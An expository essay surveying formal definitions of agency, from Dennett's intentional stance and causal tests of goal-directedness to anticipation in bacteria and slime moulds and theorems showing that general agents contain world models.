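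Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, apply this idea to three of Dennett's examples, including a falling stone and a thermostat. Someone who says that the stone wants to reach the ground still has to explain why it follows a parabola, whereas Newton's laws give the path directly. The thermostat is a borderline case because "heat if the temperature is below the setting" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally short and predict the same behaviour.

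The last example is AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. Its policy network picks a move directly from the board position, and it plays well even without searching through possible continuations. A mechanical description of this network would mostly be a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but "it wants to win at Go" takes six words. The network is purely reactive, like the thermostat, so the intentional stance can work very well for a system that never looks ahead.

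Dennett's criterion is attractive because it excludes the rock without excluding all machines. But it leaves "better" undefined, and it seems to depend on who is predicting. An engineer with a wiring diagram has less need to attribute goals to a machine than a visitor who has only seen its control panel.

### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues replace the human observer with a calculation. They call a system a device if one describes it by a rule that goes from inputs to outputs. They call it an agent if one describes it by a goal and assumes that it mostly chooses actions that serve the goal. Given a record of inputs x and outputs y, and starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives

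P(agent | x, y) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

M_g is the probability of the system's actual outputs, averaged over all the goals under consideration, and M_d is the same average over all the input-output rules. A large family of rules can fit almost any behaviour, but averaging spreads its probability over everything the system might have done, which leaves little for what it did.

In the experiments, a triangle moves up, down, left or right on a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. When a device controls the triangle, each move depends on what is in the cell ahead and on the last move. Six kinds of cell and four possible last moves make 24 situations, so there are more than a hundred trillion possible fixed rules. An agent instead takes a shortest route to one of the four balloons, making mistakes at some unknown rate.

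Suppose the triangle is facing right and takes ten steps along an empty corridor towards the red balloon, with the other balloons behind it. If its goal is the red balloon, all ten steps are correct. If every error rate is equally likely, the probability of ten correct steps is 1/11, and the red balloon has a quarter of the weight, so M_g is about 1/44. For a device, all ten steps happen in the same situation, and it could have any preference among the four moves. Averaging over those preferences gives M_d = 3! × 10!/13! = 1/286. The probability that the triangle is an agent is then (1/44) / (1/44 + 1/286), or about 87 per cent.

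The real runs were longer. Each score in the table below is the negative natural logarithm of the probability of the triangle's moves under a description. A lower score means a better fit, and a difference of 2.3 means a tenfold difference in probability.

| What the triangle did | Device score | Agent score | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
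| Went straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Took 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Headed for one balloon, then for another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, narrowly |

Most of these results match what a person would say. The calculation also works for an incompetent agent, since the triangle that took nearly twice as many steps as it needed is still classified as an agent. For the triangle that changed course, Orseau and colleagues had to allow for agents that occasionally switch goals. Without that allowance, the agent score rises to 92.1 and the triangle is classified as a device.

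The wall-follower is less convincing. Avoiding walls seems a natural goal to attribute to it, but that goal wasn't among the four that the calculation considered. If it had been, the agent description would presumably have scored much better, so the verdict depends on which goals someone chose to list.

One could avoid choosing a list by including every goal and every rule that a computer program can express, and giving shorter programs more weight, as Legg and Hutter do with environments. But then some of the "devices" are programs that contain a goal and a planner. Such a program predicts an agent's behaviour as well as the agent description does, and is longer only by the length of the planner. The agent description can therefore never be favoured over the device description by more than a fixed factor, however long one watches. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising programs that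 take a long time to run. That can make everything look like an agent, so they suggest doubling the length penalty on goals to compensate. The only justification for this correction seems to be that it gives the verdicts people expected. They do describe the result as a subjective probability, which reflects the observer's biases and background knowledge.

### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

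Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, make two objections to this method. The method can't do much with a system that makes only one yes-or-no choice, because any description of that choice is already about as short as it can be. It also considers only what a system did. A rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe stops the water perfectly, but only by accident. Similarly, a puck sliding down the corridor towards the red balloon would leave the same record as the triangle and get the same 87 per cent.

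"Discovering Agents" proposes that an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world in a different way. A rock blocking a pipe would stay the same size if someone fitted a wider pipe, so it is not an agent. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would change the price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price, so it is an agent.

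Their simplest example is a mouse on a row of three icy squares. The mouse starts in the middle and chooses to go left or right. It ends up where it meant to go with probability p = 0.75, and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9, and otherwise on the left. The causal graph is

D → X → U

where D is the mouse's choice, X is where it ends up, and U is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't.

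Each of these variables also has a mechanism, which determines how the variable depends on the ones before it. The mechanism of X is the slipperiness p, the mechanism of U is the cheese's location q, and the mechanism of D is the mouse's decision rule. To run the test, an experimenter changes p or q, gives the mouse enough trials to get used to the change, and checks whether its decision rule has changed too.

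If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). If it chooses left, it gets the cheese the rest of the time.

| p | q | Cheese if it chooses right | Cheese if it chooses left | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |

A mouse that goes right to get cheese will go left if the experimenter moves the cheese to the left, or if the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually slides the opposite way from the one it chose. If both things happen, it goes right. The experimenter therefore draws two more arrows to the mouse's decision rule, from the mechanisms of X and U.

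Two further experiments separate the mouse's goal from its means. In the first, the experimenter tosses a coin to decide whether the mouse gets cheese, wherever it ends up. The mouse stops adjusting to changes in p, because the slipperiness of the ice no longer affects its chance of getting cheese. Its position therefore mattered only as a way to get cheese. In the second, the experimenter tosses a coin to decide whether the mouse goes left or right, whatever it chose. The mouse then stops adjusting even to the location of the cheese, which shows that its decision rule had been responding to the consequences of its choice. The procedure uses these results to label D as a decision and U as what the decision is for.

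We can run the same test on a thermostat. Let D be whether the thermostat switches the heater on, X what the heater does to the air, and U whether the room ends up near the set temperature. Suppose someone secretly replaces the heater with a unit that cools. The best rule is now to switch the unit on when the room is too hot, but the thermostat still switches it on when the room is too cold, which makes the room colder. The thermostat is not an agent, because its rule doesn't change.

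The result is different if we include the thermostat's designers, who would have wired it the other way round if they had known that the unit would cool. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with its creation process as an agent. They say the same of programs that learn by trial and error. Once training is over and the policy is frozen, the program won't adapt if its actions start to have different effects, so in general the policy alone isn't an agent. But training in the changed environment would have produced a different policy, so the training process is an agent. They conclude that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

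*E. coli* seems to be in the same position as the thermostat, since a cell never learns to stop swimming towards methylaspartate, which it can't use. A rat that had learned to press a lever for food would stop if the lever began to give it shocks. This test is therefore stricter than Okasha's concept of an intelligent agent, which both the thermostat and the bacterium meet. To pass, a system must be able to learn or reconsider, or else its maker must be counted as part of it. It doesn't need foresight, because the rat can pass by trial and error.

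The system also needs a way to find out about the change. A person who doesn't know that somebody has swapped the heater will turn it on in a cold room, just as the thermostat does. This is why the mouse gets repeated trials. A system that fails the test may not be an agent, or it may not have found out about the change.

Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure identifies exactly the right decisions and goals, but only under several assumptions. One is that agents always choose the best available policy, which real mice don't. Another is that only decisions respond to their consequences in the way described above, which comes close to assuming the definition. They also give examples where the assumptions fail. If a human and a robot share the same goal, the procedure merges them into one agent. If one agent's choice directly affects only the other agent's reward, the procedure may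 fail to detect the first agent.

Even so, the causal test separates goals from accidents better than the other two, and it requires no assumptions about minds. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts this definition and calls it "functional agency" to distinguish it from any claim about what a system experiences.

### Three classes of information processing

In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) argue that behaviour is a poor guide to agency, partly because luck affects it. For example, the best poker player at the table can still lose. They instead divide systems into three classes by what each system does to the information it receives. In the equations, I is the input, R is the output (or response), ε is random noise, and t is time.

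Class I: R(t) = α(t) I(t) + ε(t)

A Class I system multiplies its input by a number α, called the gain. The gain may change over time, but never because of the input, like a volume knob that someone else is turning. These systems have no memory, and apart from the noise, anyone who knows the gain can work out the input from the output.

Class II: R(t) = T[I(t)] + ε(t)

Here T is a transformation that can filter the input, compare it with a threshold, or combine it with a memory of earlier inputs. One can no longer recover the input from the output, but T never changes.

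Class III: R_t = T_t[I_t] + ε_t, where T_{t+1} = G(T_t, R_t)

In a Class III system the transformation changes too. After each response, a rule G produces a new transformation from the old one and the response. Kagan and colleagues claim that every agent is in Class III, though not that everything in Class III is an agent.

The researchers illustrate the classes with three simulated devices. One is a "thermostatic switch", and the other two are memristors, electrical components whose resistance depends on the voltage or current they have already received. One memristor is ordinary, while the other has an added mechanism that slowly adjusts its sensitivity and baseline to its own recent activity. The researchers gave each device a smoothly oscillating input and plotted its output against that input. The switch produced two straight lines, one for each setting of its gain. The ordinary memristor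 retraced the same loop each time, because the same voltage gave different currents depending on the earlier input. The adaptive memristor's loop shifted over time. When the researchers raised the input frequency from 0.1 to 10 cycles per second, the ordinary memristor's gain settled at a constant value, while the adaptive one's rose. These measurements can distinguish the classes, at least for three devices that the researchers designed to be different.

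The classes don't handle thermostats well, however. The paper lists "Classical on/off thermostats" under Class I and "Bang Bang thermostats" under Class II. Engineers use "bang-bang" for any controller that switches fully on or fully off, so these seem to be the same thing, and the paper doesn't explain why it separates them.

Memory might be the reason. Many thermostats have two thresholds so that they don't keep switching on and off. One might turn the heating on below 19 degrees and off above 21. At 20 degrees, the heating is on or off depending on which threshold the temperature crossed last, so the thermostat has one bit of memory and belongs in Class II. A thermostat with a single threshold at 20 has no memory.

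But the thermostat with a single threshold doesn't fit Class I either. If its heating is on, the room must be below 20 degrees, but it could be at 19 or at 5, so you can't recover the input from the output. A gain that ignores the temperature also can't turn a temperature into "on" or "off". Kagan and colleagues list thresholding as something T can do, so by their equations both kinds of thermostat should be in Class II. The simulated thermostat is really a timer, because a regular signal switches its gain regardless of the input, so the simulation doesn't support the Class I label.

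This mistake doesn't affect whether thermostats are agents, since neither class can contain agents. The boundary between Classes II and III matters more, and it has a similar problem. Kagan and colleagues put the ordinary memristor in Class II because the law that governs its changing resistance stays the same. But the adaptive memristor's sensitivity also changes according to a fixed law. Any Class III system fits the description of Class II, a system with a memory and fixed rules, if T_t is treated as part of its memory and G as the fixed rule that updates this memory. The methyl tags on *E. coli*'s receptors can equally well be described as a memory of recent concentrations or as a change in how the cell responds to attractant, and no experiment on the cell could show which description is correct.

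### Does agency depend on a frame of reference?

Each of these methods works only after someone has chosen which goals to consider, whether to include the designer, or what to count as memory. Abel and colleagues argue that such choices are unavoidable, because one can only judge whether a system is an agent relative to a frame of reference. They start from a version of Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions, in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to that goal. They argue that each of these four properties depends on a choice by the observer.

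We can draw the boundary between an agent and its surroundings in more than one place. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which we could treat as part of the person or part of their surroundings, depending on what they are doing with it. Similarly, if a learning program uses a neural network to process its observations, the agent could be the whole network and its random number generator, or only the last few layers. The computer scientist Nan Jiang showed that moving this boundary can change important facts about the agent, including which policy is best for it.

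A bird flapping its wings is the source of its own movement, unlike a wall knocked down by a wrecking ball. To make this distinction precise, Abel and colleagues use the causal test, whose results depend on which variables are in the causal graph. In an example from Kenton and colleagues, the graph includes a blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer itself, and whether its readings are correct. The blueprint is then the decision, and correct readings are the goal. If a modeller leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision. If she leaves out only the readings, the blueprint is still the decision, but the goal becomes having the right kind of thermometer. The graph's level of detail can also change the result. One common kind of learning program has an "actor" that chooses actions and a "critic" that predicts how much reward they will bring. A detailed graph of this program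 contains two agents, while a coarser one contains only one.

Every behaviour fits some goal, so an observer needs a further principle to decide which goals are meaningful. The observer could prefer simple goals or, following Dennett, ask whether it is useful to describe the system as having a goal.

Whether a system is adaptive depends on what counts as a change. The engineer Lotfi Zadeh argued in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something, so the useful question is what it adapts to. If a policy always chooses the same action in the same situation, one observer may call it adaptive because its actions vary with the situation, while another calls it fixed because the policy itself never changes. The same difficulty arose between Class II and Class III.

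Abel and colleagues say their argument is purely philosophical. They don't define a frame mathematically or prove that agency depends on one, though they hope someone will. They expect other definitions of agency to be frame-dependent too, but they argue for this in detail only for their own four conditions.

In a footnote, Kagan and colleagues object that this view makes agency a property of a perspective and not of the system, so agency could no longer be objective. Abel and colleagues encourage this reading by calling the choice of frame arbitrary. But something can depend on a frame without being arbitrary. A passenger sitting on a train is at rest relative to the train and moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track, and both are facts. Similarly, it is true that a thermostat wouldn't adapt to a reversed heater, and also true that the larger system of the thermostat and its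 designers would.

The comparison with motion isn't perfect. Physicists have equations for converting a speed from one frame to another, and nobody has anything similar for agency. But in one respect agency is less arbitrary than speed, because some frames are plainly better than others. In the thermometer example, someone whose graph includes all three variables can explain why the two smaller graphs gave their results, but someone with only a smaller graph can't explain the larger one.

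Some goals also explain behaviour better than others. If every outcome has a reward of zero, all four moves on the grid are equally good, so this "goal" gives ten steps to the right a probability of 1/4¹⁰, or about one in a million. The goal of reaching the red balloon gives them a probability of 1/11, which is a good reason to choose a principle that favours this goal. The broken thermostat's supposed goal predicts its behaviour, but so does "it always brings the room to 20 degrees", which is at least as short and doesn't mention a goal.

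Adaptation is the one case where the choice of label seems arbitrary, since "a fixed rule with a memory" and "a changing rule" can describe exactly the same behaviour. We can still ask whether the system would act differently if its actions had different effects, and the answer doesn't depend on the label.

The objection that agency becomes a matter of perspective has some force against the intentional stance and the calculation that formalises it, because their verdicts depend on what the observer knows and can compute. AlphaGo's policy network might be an agent to us and a device to someone who could predict every move from the numbers inside it. The objection has much less force against the causal test, because once the system and the change are specified, the system's response doesn't depend on the observer. Kagan and colleagues' classes also depend on a choice of frame, such as what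 to count as part of the system. A room stores heat, so even a thermostat with a single threshold becomes a system with a memory if the room is included.

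## Does an intelligent agent need foresight?

A rat will stop pressing a lever that shocks it, but only after a few shocks. If it could predict what the lever would do, it wouldn't need any. Dennett used this difference to classify creatures in *Kinds of Minds* (1996). A Darwinian creature has fixed responses from birth, and it dies if they are bad enough. A Skinnerian creature (after the psychologist B. F. Skinner) tries different actions and repeats the ones that bring good results. A Popperian creature (after the philosopher Karl Popper, who said that this ability lets our hypotheses die in our stead) tests possible actions in some kind of inner model and discards the worst of them before acting.

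Only the Popperian creature has foresight, because only it chooses actions by predicting what they would lead to. Most definitions of an agent do not require foresight. Okasha's intelligent agents can be Darwinian creatures, and so can the protocells of Barandiaran and colleagues. A Skinnerian creature passes the causal test of Kenton and colleagues, and it presumably meets Dretske's requirement that an agent learn to produce its outputs selectively.

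In *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025) count only Popperian agents as agents. Such an agent must be able to build a model of its world, use the model to evaluate the likely consequences of different actions, and reliably take the action with the highest expected utility. Their example is someone deciding whether to walk to campus or take the bus. Getting wet is worth −10 and exercise is worth +5, so walking is worth −5 if it rains and +5 if it doesn't. With a 0.8 chance of rain, the expected utility of walking is (0.8 × −5) + (0.2 × 5) = −3, so the bus is the better choice if its expected utility is higher than −3.

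Adlam and colleagues accept that other fields may need looser concepts of agency. They chose this one because they wanted to know whether a purely quantum system could deliberate as people do, and a thermostat doesn't deliberate. They also cite an experiment in which people's sense of agency was strongest when their possible actions led to different outcomes. But a sense of agency is how acting feels, which is separate from whether a system acts.

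An agent can do more than react to the present without being able to deliberate about the future. Evolution can produce a fixed response that suits what usually happens next, and an individual can learn when an event is due without predicting the effects of its actions. Experimenters have found some evidence of both in single cells.

### Preparing for what usually comes next

When *E. coli* enters a mammal's mouth, its surroundings warm to about 37 °C straight away, but it doesn't run out of oxygen until it reaches the gut. In 2008 Ilias Tagkopoulos and colleagues tested whether the bacterium prepares for low oxygen as soon as it gets warm. *The cognitive cell* presents this as a test of the view that bacteria only sense a condition and respond to it. On that view, warmth should switch on the genes that help with heat but not the genes that help with low oxygen.

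Each condition switched on both sets of genes, according to *Natural Variation in Preparation for Nutrient Depletion Reveals a Cost–Benefit Tradeoff*. When bacteria then evolved in the laboratory under repeated heat shocks with plenty of oxygen, the two responses stopped occurring together. Evolution couldn't have removed the link so easily if it were an unavoidable result of how the cell is built, so it presumably lasted in nature because it was useful there.

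However, low oxygen also switched on the heat genes. That half of the link can't be preparation, because a cell in the gut has already been warm for a while by the time it runs out of oxygen. Perhaps the whole link only reflects that the two conditions occur together.

Yeast gives better evidence that the order matters. In 2009 Amir Mitchell and colleagues reported that exposing domesticated yeast to the stresses of early fermentation made it resistant to those of late fermentation, but not the reverse. A general stress response would have protected the yeast in both directions. They found a similar one-way link in *E. coli* between lactose and maltose, sugars the bacterium usually meets in that order as it moves through the gut.

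A falling food supply can also serve as a warning. The bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus* gathers into mounds called fruiting bodies. *The cognitive cell* describes evidence that a drop in nutrients short of starvation is enough to start this process, which stops if the supply recovers. Biologists had long assumed that the bacteria gathered because they were starving.

Some apparent cases of preparation may be accidental. The proteins that control genes often bind to the wrong stretches of DNA, and *Experimental Evolution of Anticipatory Regulation in Escherichia coli* describes crosstalk between control systems as ubiquitous, so a gene might switch on before it is needed. *Indirect and suboptimal control of gene expression is widespread in bacteria* reports a systematic search for anticipation in *Shewanella oneidensis*. If growing in condition A prepares the cell for condition B, then genes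 that the cell needs in B but not in A should already be more active in A. The researchers checked 203 pairs of conditions and found only two statistically significant cases. In the stronger one, cells growing on amino acids switched on genes for growing on gelatin, a protein. The researchers suspected that this happened because the bacterium can't distinguish amino acids from the short amino-acid chains that gelatin provides.

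Most of these laboratory conditions probably don't follow one another in nature, so the search doesn't count heavily against the other results. But it shows that a response can suit later conditions for reasons unrelated to them. The positive evidence is also fairly limited. *Understanding the Formation and Mechanism of Anticipatory Responses in Escherichia coli* looked for anticipation across seven food sources and counted only two earlier studies that had reported it in this species.

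*Biological Prescience* points out that this kind of anticipation would have no obvious use in an unchanging environment, but can be very useful when changes follow a reliable pattern. According to the paper, it is most useful when the organism takes a long time to respond and its environment is highly uncertain, though it wastes energy if the cue is misleading.

Even in the best cases, the cell doesn't have to predict anything, just as a bird can fly south when it gets cold without having any idea of winter. A cell in a warm flask full of oxygen still prepares for the gut, even though it will never reach one.

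### Learning when a pulse is due

In 2008 Tetsu Saigusa and colleagues exposed the slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* to short bouts of cold, dry air, which slow its crawling, at regular intervals such as once an hour. After three bouts the researchers stopped, but many of the slime moulds still slowed down when the fourth was due. Evolution can't have fixed this response, because the experimenters had just made up the rhythm. Reid (2023) adds in *Thoughts from the forest floor* that the slime moulds went back to crawling normally when no more bouts came, but that a single bout six hours later could bring the anticipatory slowing back.

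Depending on the interval, 35 to 60 per cent of the slime moulds slowed down when a bout was due but didn't come. About 10 per cent did so three times in a row, and 40 per cent never did. These figures come from *Anticipation of periodic events influences cell motility in amoeba proteus* (Mueller, Martin and colleagues, 2026), which reports a similar experiment on a different single-celled organism.

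*Amoeba proteus* crawls by streaming its contents forward, and a sudden bright light slows or stops the streaming. Mueller and colleagues tested 21 cells individually in the dark, exposing each one four times to violet light (405 nanometres). Each exposure lasted 10 or 20 seconds, with 60 to 100 seconds of darkness in between. The researchers then left the cell in the dark and measured its streaming at the next three times the light would have come on. The table gives the median speeds in micrometres per second.

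| | 20 seconds before | During | 20 seconds after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth exposure | 20.4 | 7.3 | 16.6 |
| First missing exposure | 23.3 | 16.2 | 20.5 |
| Second missing exposure | 22.9 | 23.2 | 23.6 |
| Third missing exposure | 25.5 | 23.7 | 22.0 |

At the first missing light exposure, the cells still slowed by about 30 per cent, about half the effect of a real exposure. At the second and third, their speed did not change significantly.

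Mueller and colleagues also assessed each cell separately, counting it as anticipating the light if its speed over its slowest three seconds or so was more than 20 per cent below its median speed just before. By this standard, 19 of the 21 cells anticipated the first missing exposure and six anticipated all three, so they concluded that about a third of the cells kept the rhythm for several minutes. This conclusion is weak because, by their own figures, 12 of the 21 cells slowed by more than 20 per cent in at least one of two comparison periods before they had received any light. A cell's slowest moment will usually be below its median, and some cells will pass the threshold three times by luck.

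The result for the first missing exposure is more convincing, but it needs a control group that received its exposures at irregular intervals. Perhaps a cell that has had four exposures slows down again after a minute or so, whether or not the exposures were regular. Cells on different rhythms slowed about equally often, which counts against a fixed delay, but there were only four to eight cells for each length of darkness. The people who measured the streaming also knew when the missing exposures were due.

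If these results hold up, the cells learned only when to use a response they already had. The slime mould slowed down in cold air from the start, and nothing rewarded it for slowing down early. So this isn't Skinnerian learning, even though it happens within a single lifetime.

### Does an oscillator anticipate anything?

The leading explanation of the slime mould's timing is that the cell contains many chemical oscillators with different natural periods. Regular pulses of cold would strengthen the oscillators whose periods match the interval between pulses, because each pulse would arrive at the same point in the cycle, like well-timed pushes on a swing. In the other oscillators, the effects of the pulses would partly cancel out. When the pulses stopped, the matching oscillators would keep going for a few cycles and peak when the next pulse was due.

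This would explain why the slime mould slows down on time and why it gives up after a while. Its tubes do oscillate, pumping fluid back and forth every one to five minutes, but Reid describes the use of such oscillations to time intervals as possible and still untested. The idea is more speculative for *Amoeba proteus*, which has no such pumping. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the cell's actin, a protein it uses to crawl, might oscillate. In another amoeba, the actin system responds most strongly to stimuli about 20 seconds apart, whereas the light pulses Mueller and colleagues used started 70 to 120 seconds apart.

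Other researchers have reproduced the slime mould's behaviour in a model of a circuit with only a few electronic parts, including a memristor. A child's swing also keeps moving in time for a while after the parent stops pushing, without anticipating the next push.

The swing can't adopt a new rhythm, because the length of its ropes sets its period, and its motion doesn't prepare it for anything. The slime mould seems to adopt new rhythms, but nobody has shown that it benefits from slowing down early. *Environmental fluctuations and their effects on microbial communities, populations and individuals* describes the daily clock of cyanobacteria, bacteria that live by photosynthesis. Some of them use the clock to separate photosynthesis from capturing nitrogen from the air, because photosynthesis releases oxygen, which blocks the enzyme that captures nitrogen. They photosynthesise by day and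 start making more of the enzyme just before dark. This preparation is clearly useful, but they inherit the clock's period rather than adopting a new one.

An oscillator can anticipate in a meaningful sense if its timing prepares the organism for what is coming, but it doesn't give the organism foresight. The sun sets at the same time whatever a bacterium does, so a clock can't help the bacterium compare one action with another. That comparison requires a world model, which is information about what would follow from each action.

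### Brooks's robots

In the 1980s, many robots built a map of their surroundings and planned a route on it before moving. The roboticist Rodney Brooks thought this was a mistake. His robot Allen had three layers of control and no map. The lowest layer moved it away from obstacles, the next made it wander off in a new direction about every ten seconds, and the third headed it towards distant places that its sonar had detected. In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), Brooks argued that the world is its own best model. A robot that can look again at any moment doesn't need to store a description that will soon be out of date.

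Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, interpret Brooks as claiming that all intelligent behaviour can come from loops of perception and action like these. They prove a theorem that seems to contradict this claim.

The theorem applies to environments with finitely many states, where the agent always sees the current state and can eventually reach any state from any other. Let P be the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. These probabilities never change, and a list of all of them would be a complete model of the environment. Two numbers describe how capable the agent is.

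- The goal depth n is the number of sub-goals that the agent can achieve in order. "Clean the kitchen, then clean the living room, then return to the charger" has a depth of three. Goals can also be of the either-or kind, and their depth is that of the longest alternative.
- The failure rate δ measures how far the agent falls short of the best possible agent. For every goal up to depth n, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. If the best possible agent would succeed 80 per cent of the time and δ is 0.1, this agent must succeed at least 72 per cent of the time.

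Richens and colleagues show that anyone who can set such an agent goals and watch what it does can work out an estimate P̂ of each probability. For any n greater than 1, the error of this estimate is at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

Suppose that P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1.

| Goal depth n | Largest possible error |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 |
| 11 | 0.24 |
| 101 | 0.07 |

For a probability of 0.5, the bound is uninformative at a depth of 2, because no estimate can be wrong by more than 0.5. At a depth of 101, the estimate must lie between about 0.43 and 0.57. The model of a much worse agent can also be recovered if its goals are deep enough. With a failure rate of 0.9, the bound falls to 0.07 at a depth of about 900.

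The proof relies on the choices an agent makes between goals. Suppose a robot faces a stiff door that opens on 70 per cent of pushes. We tell it to push the door ten times and to aim for either at most r openings or more than r, with its first move committing it to one or the other. If r is 6, "more than 6" is better, with a 65 per cent chance of success. If r is 7, "at most 7" is better, with a 62 per cent chance. A good robot will therefore switch from "more than r" to "at most r" when r goes from 6 to 7, and from this we can infer that the door opens about 70 per cent of the time without observing the door or looking inside the robot. A robot with a failure rate of 0.1 has to switch at the same place, since the wrong choice on either side would reduce its chance of success by far more than a tenth. Repeating this for every action in every state gives the whole model.

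Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem didn't strictly apply to them. The average error of the recovered model still fell as the agents mastered deeper goals, at about the rate expected from the theorem.

In a 1970 paper often cited on this question, Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby claimed to have proved that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system, which would apply even to a thermostat. Richens and colleagues object that the proof shows only that, under some strong assumptions, the best regulator always does the same thing in the same state. A device that did the same thing in *every* state could meet that description, but it would be a poor model of the system.

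### Who needs a model?

The new theorem doesn't cover Brooks's robots either. The robot Allen had a few built-in behaviours, and nobody could tell it to visit the door, then the window, then the door again. *E. coli* can't take instructions while it climbs a gradient, and a thermostat accepts different settings but not a sequence of goals. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that any of them needs a model. It contradicts only Brooks's extrapolation from simple robots to intelligence in general.

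Even there, Brooks could reply that he was arguing against explicit maps and plans, and that the information might be spread through a robot's reflexes without forming a map. That reply seems right, but it gives up part of the original idea. A robot can see whether the door is open now, but not how many of the next ten pushes will open it, so it needs information from somewhere else. It could try the door a few times first, but then it would fail any task it had to get right on the first try.

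Richens and colleagues also prove that a "myopic" agent, whose goals must be met immediately after its first action, needs no model even to act perfectly. Suppose that one button opens a door 60 per cent of the time and another opens it 30 per cent of the time. The agent only has to know that the first is better, and it would behave the same way if the figures were 99 and 1 per cent. An observer therefore can't narrow down either probability from its behaviour. This changes with longer tasks, because the agent has to compare the probabilities of different sequences of events.

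*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the main theorem to agents that choose partly at random, provided their failure rate is below one half. The limit makes sense because an agent that tossed a coin between the two alternatives would always have at least half the best possible chance of success, and its choices would reveal nothing. Randomness also hides some of what the agent has learned, so the bound is looser. For P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and a goal depth of 101, it rises from about 0.07 to about 0.12.

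Cifuentes also extends the theorem to agents that can't see the whole state of their environment. Oddly, even an agent that gets the same observation in every state, and so can't tell where it is, must have the right probabilities in its policy. Cifuentes explains that the proof sets no time limit, so after its first move the agent can do as well as possible by moving at random until it happens to have tried the relevant action often enough. The goals also refer to the true states, so the agent can achieve one without knowing that it has. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, a blind agent could be perfect without a model, and a penalty for slowness might also make the result false. The extension is mathematically sound, but it tells us little about how a real animal or robot with poor senses could acquire a model.

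An earlier theorem covers changes in the environment rather than new goals. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) shows that an agent that can adapt to a large enough set of changes must have learned an approximate model of what causes what. The proof covers decisions that don't themselves affect the environment, such as classifying an image. Richens and colleagues point out that adapting to changes takes more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a stable world. An agent in a stable world could plan well knowing only that smoke and fire occur together, but if somebody brought in a smoke machine, it would need to know which one causes the other.

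This seems close to Kenton and colleagues' causal test, but the mouse in their example gets repeated trials after each change, so it can pass without having a causal model beforehand.

### Having a model and using it

Richens and colleagues say their theorem shows only that the agent's policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan.

A lookup table can make the same choices as a planning program without predicting anything. Suppose engineers run the program on every combination of history and goal up to some depth, record what it does in each case, and then delete it. We can query the resulting table about the door and get the same estimate, but any foresight that went into the table was the program's.

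Adlam and colleagues answer that such a table is impossible in practice, and that it would fail for any situation or goal its engineers hadn't included. They are right that the table would be too large. In the environment with 20 states and 5 actions, Cifuentes's way of counting gives more than 10¹²⁰ either-or goals whose alternatives have just two steps each. Any real system that could handle all of them would have to work out most of its answers when it needed them, which seems difficult without something like prediction.

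But this argument is about storage space, and it isn't part of the theorem. Adlam and colleagues cite the theorem as a reason to think a well-trained neural network must in effect be using a world model, which goes beyond what Richens and colleagues proved. The proof needs only a small set of goals. For the door, it needs the robot's eleven answers for r = 0 to r = 10, and a slip of paper listing them would "contain" the door's probability in the theorem's sense.

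To find out whether a system uses its model, researchers have to change the model and see whether the behaviour changes too. In a neural network, they can sometimes do this directly, by altering the internal activity that represents some fact and checking whether the network acts as if the fact had changed. In animals, psychologists change the model through experience. In the early 1980s, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets. Later, away from the lever, they made the rats ill after eating the pellets. When the rats could press the lever again, they pressed it less, even though no pellets came out during the test. Pressing had never made them ill, so they couldn't have learned this by trial and error at the lever. They must have combined two facts, that pressing produces pellets and that pellets are now bad.

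Adams found that rats with much more training kept pressing the lever even after the illness. They had presumably learned just as much about the lever, but pressing it had become a habit. The same rat can therefore be Popperian about one lever and Skinnerian about another, and we can't tell which from how well it got pellets before the illness.

### What foresight adds

An intelligent agent in Okasha's sense doesn't need foresight. The overtrained rat still senses the lever and responds to it, so it would be strange to say the rat isn't an agent while it presses from habit. Adlam and colleagues don't have to say that, because they require only the ability to deliberate, which the rat has. But then the habitual press counts as an agent's act because the rat could deliberate, even though it isn't deliberating when it presses.

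Foresight reduces the number of mistakes an agent has to make before it gets something right. In a flask that always had plenty of oxygen, *E. coli* needed generations of evolution to stop preparing for low oxygen, and most of the cells in the meantime responded wrongly. A Skinnerian rat needs a few shocks to learn to avoid a lever, while a rat that can combine two facts it already knows can avoid it without being shocked. This difference matters most for long tasks that an agent has never tried. Richens and colleagues show that for these tasks the agent must at least have the information a planner would use.

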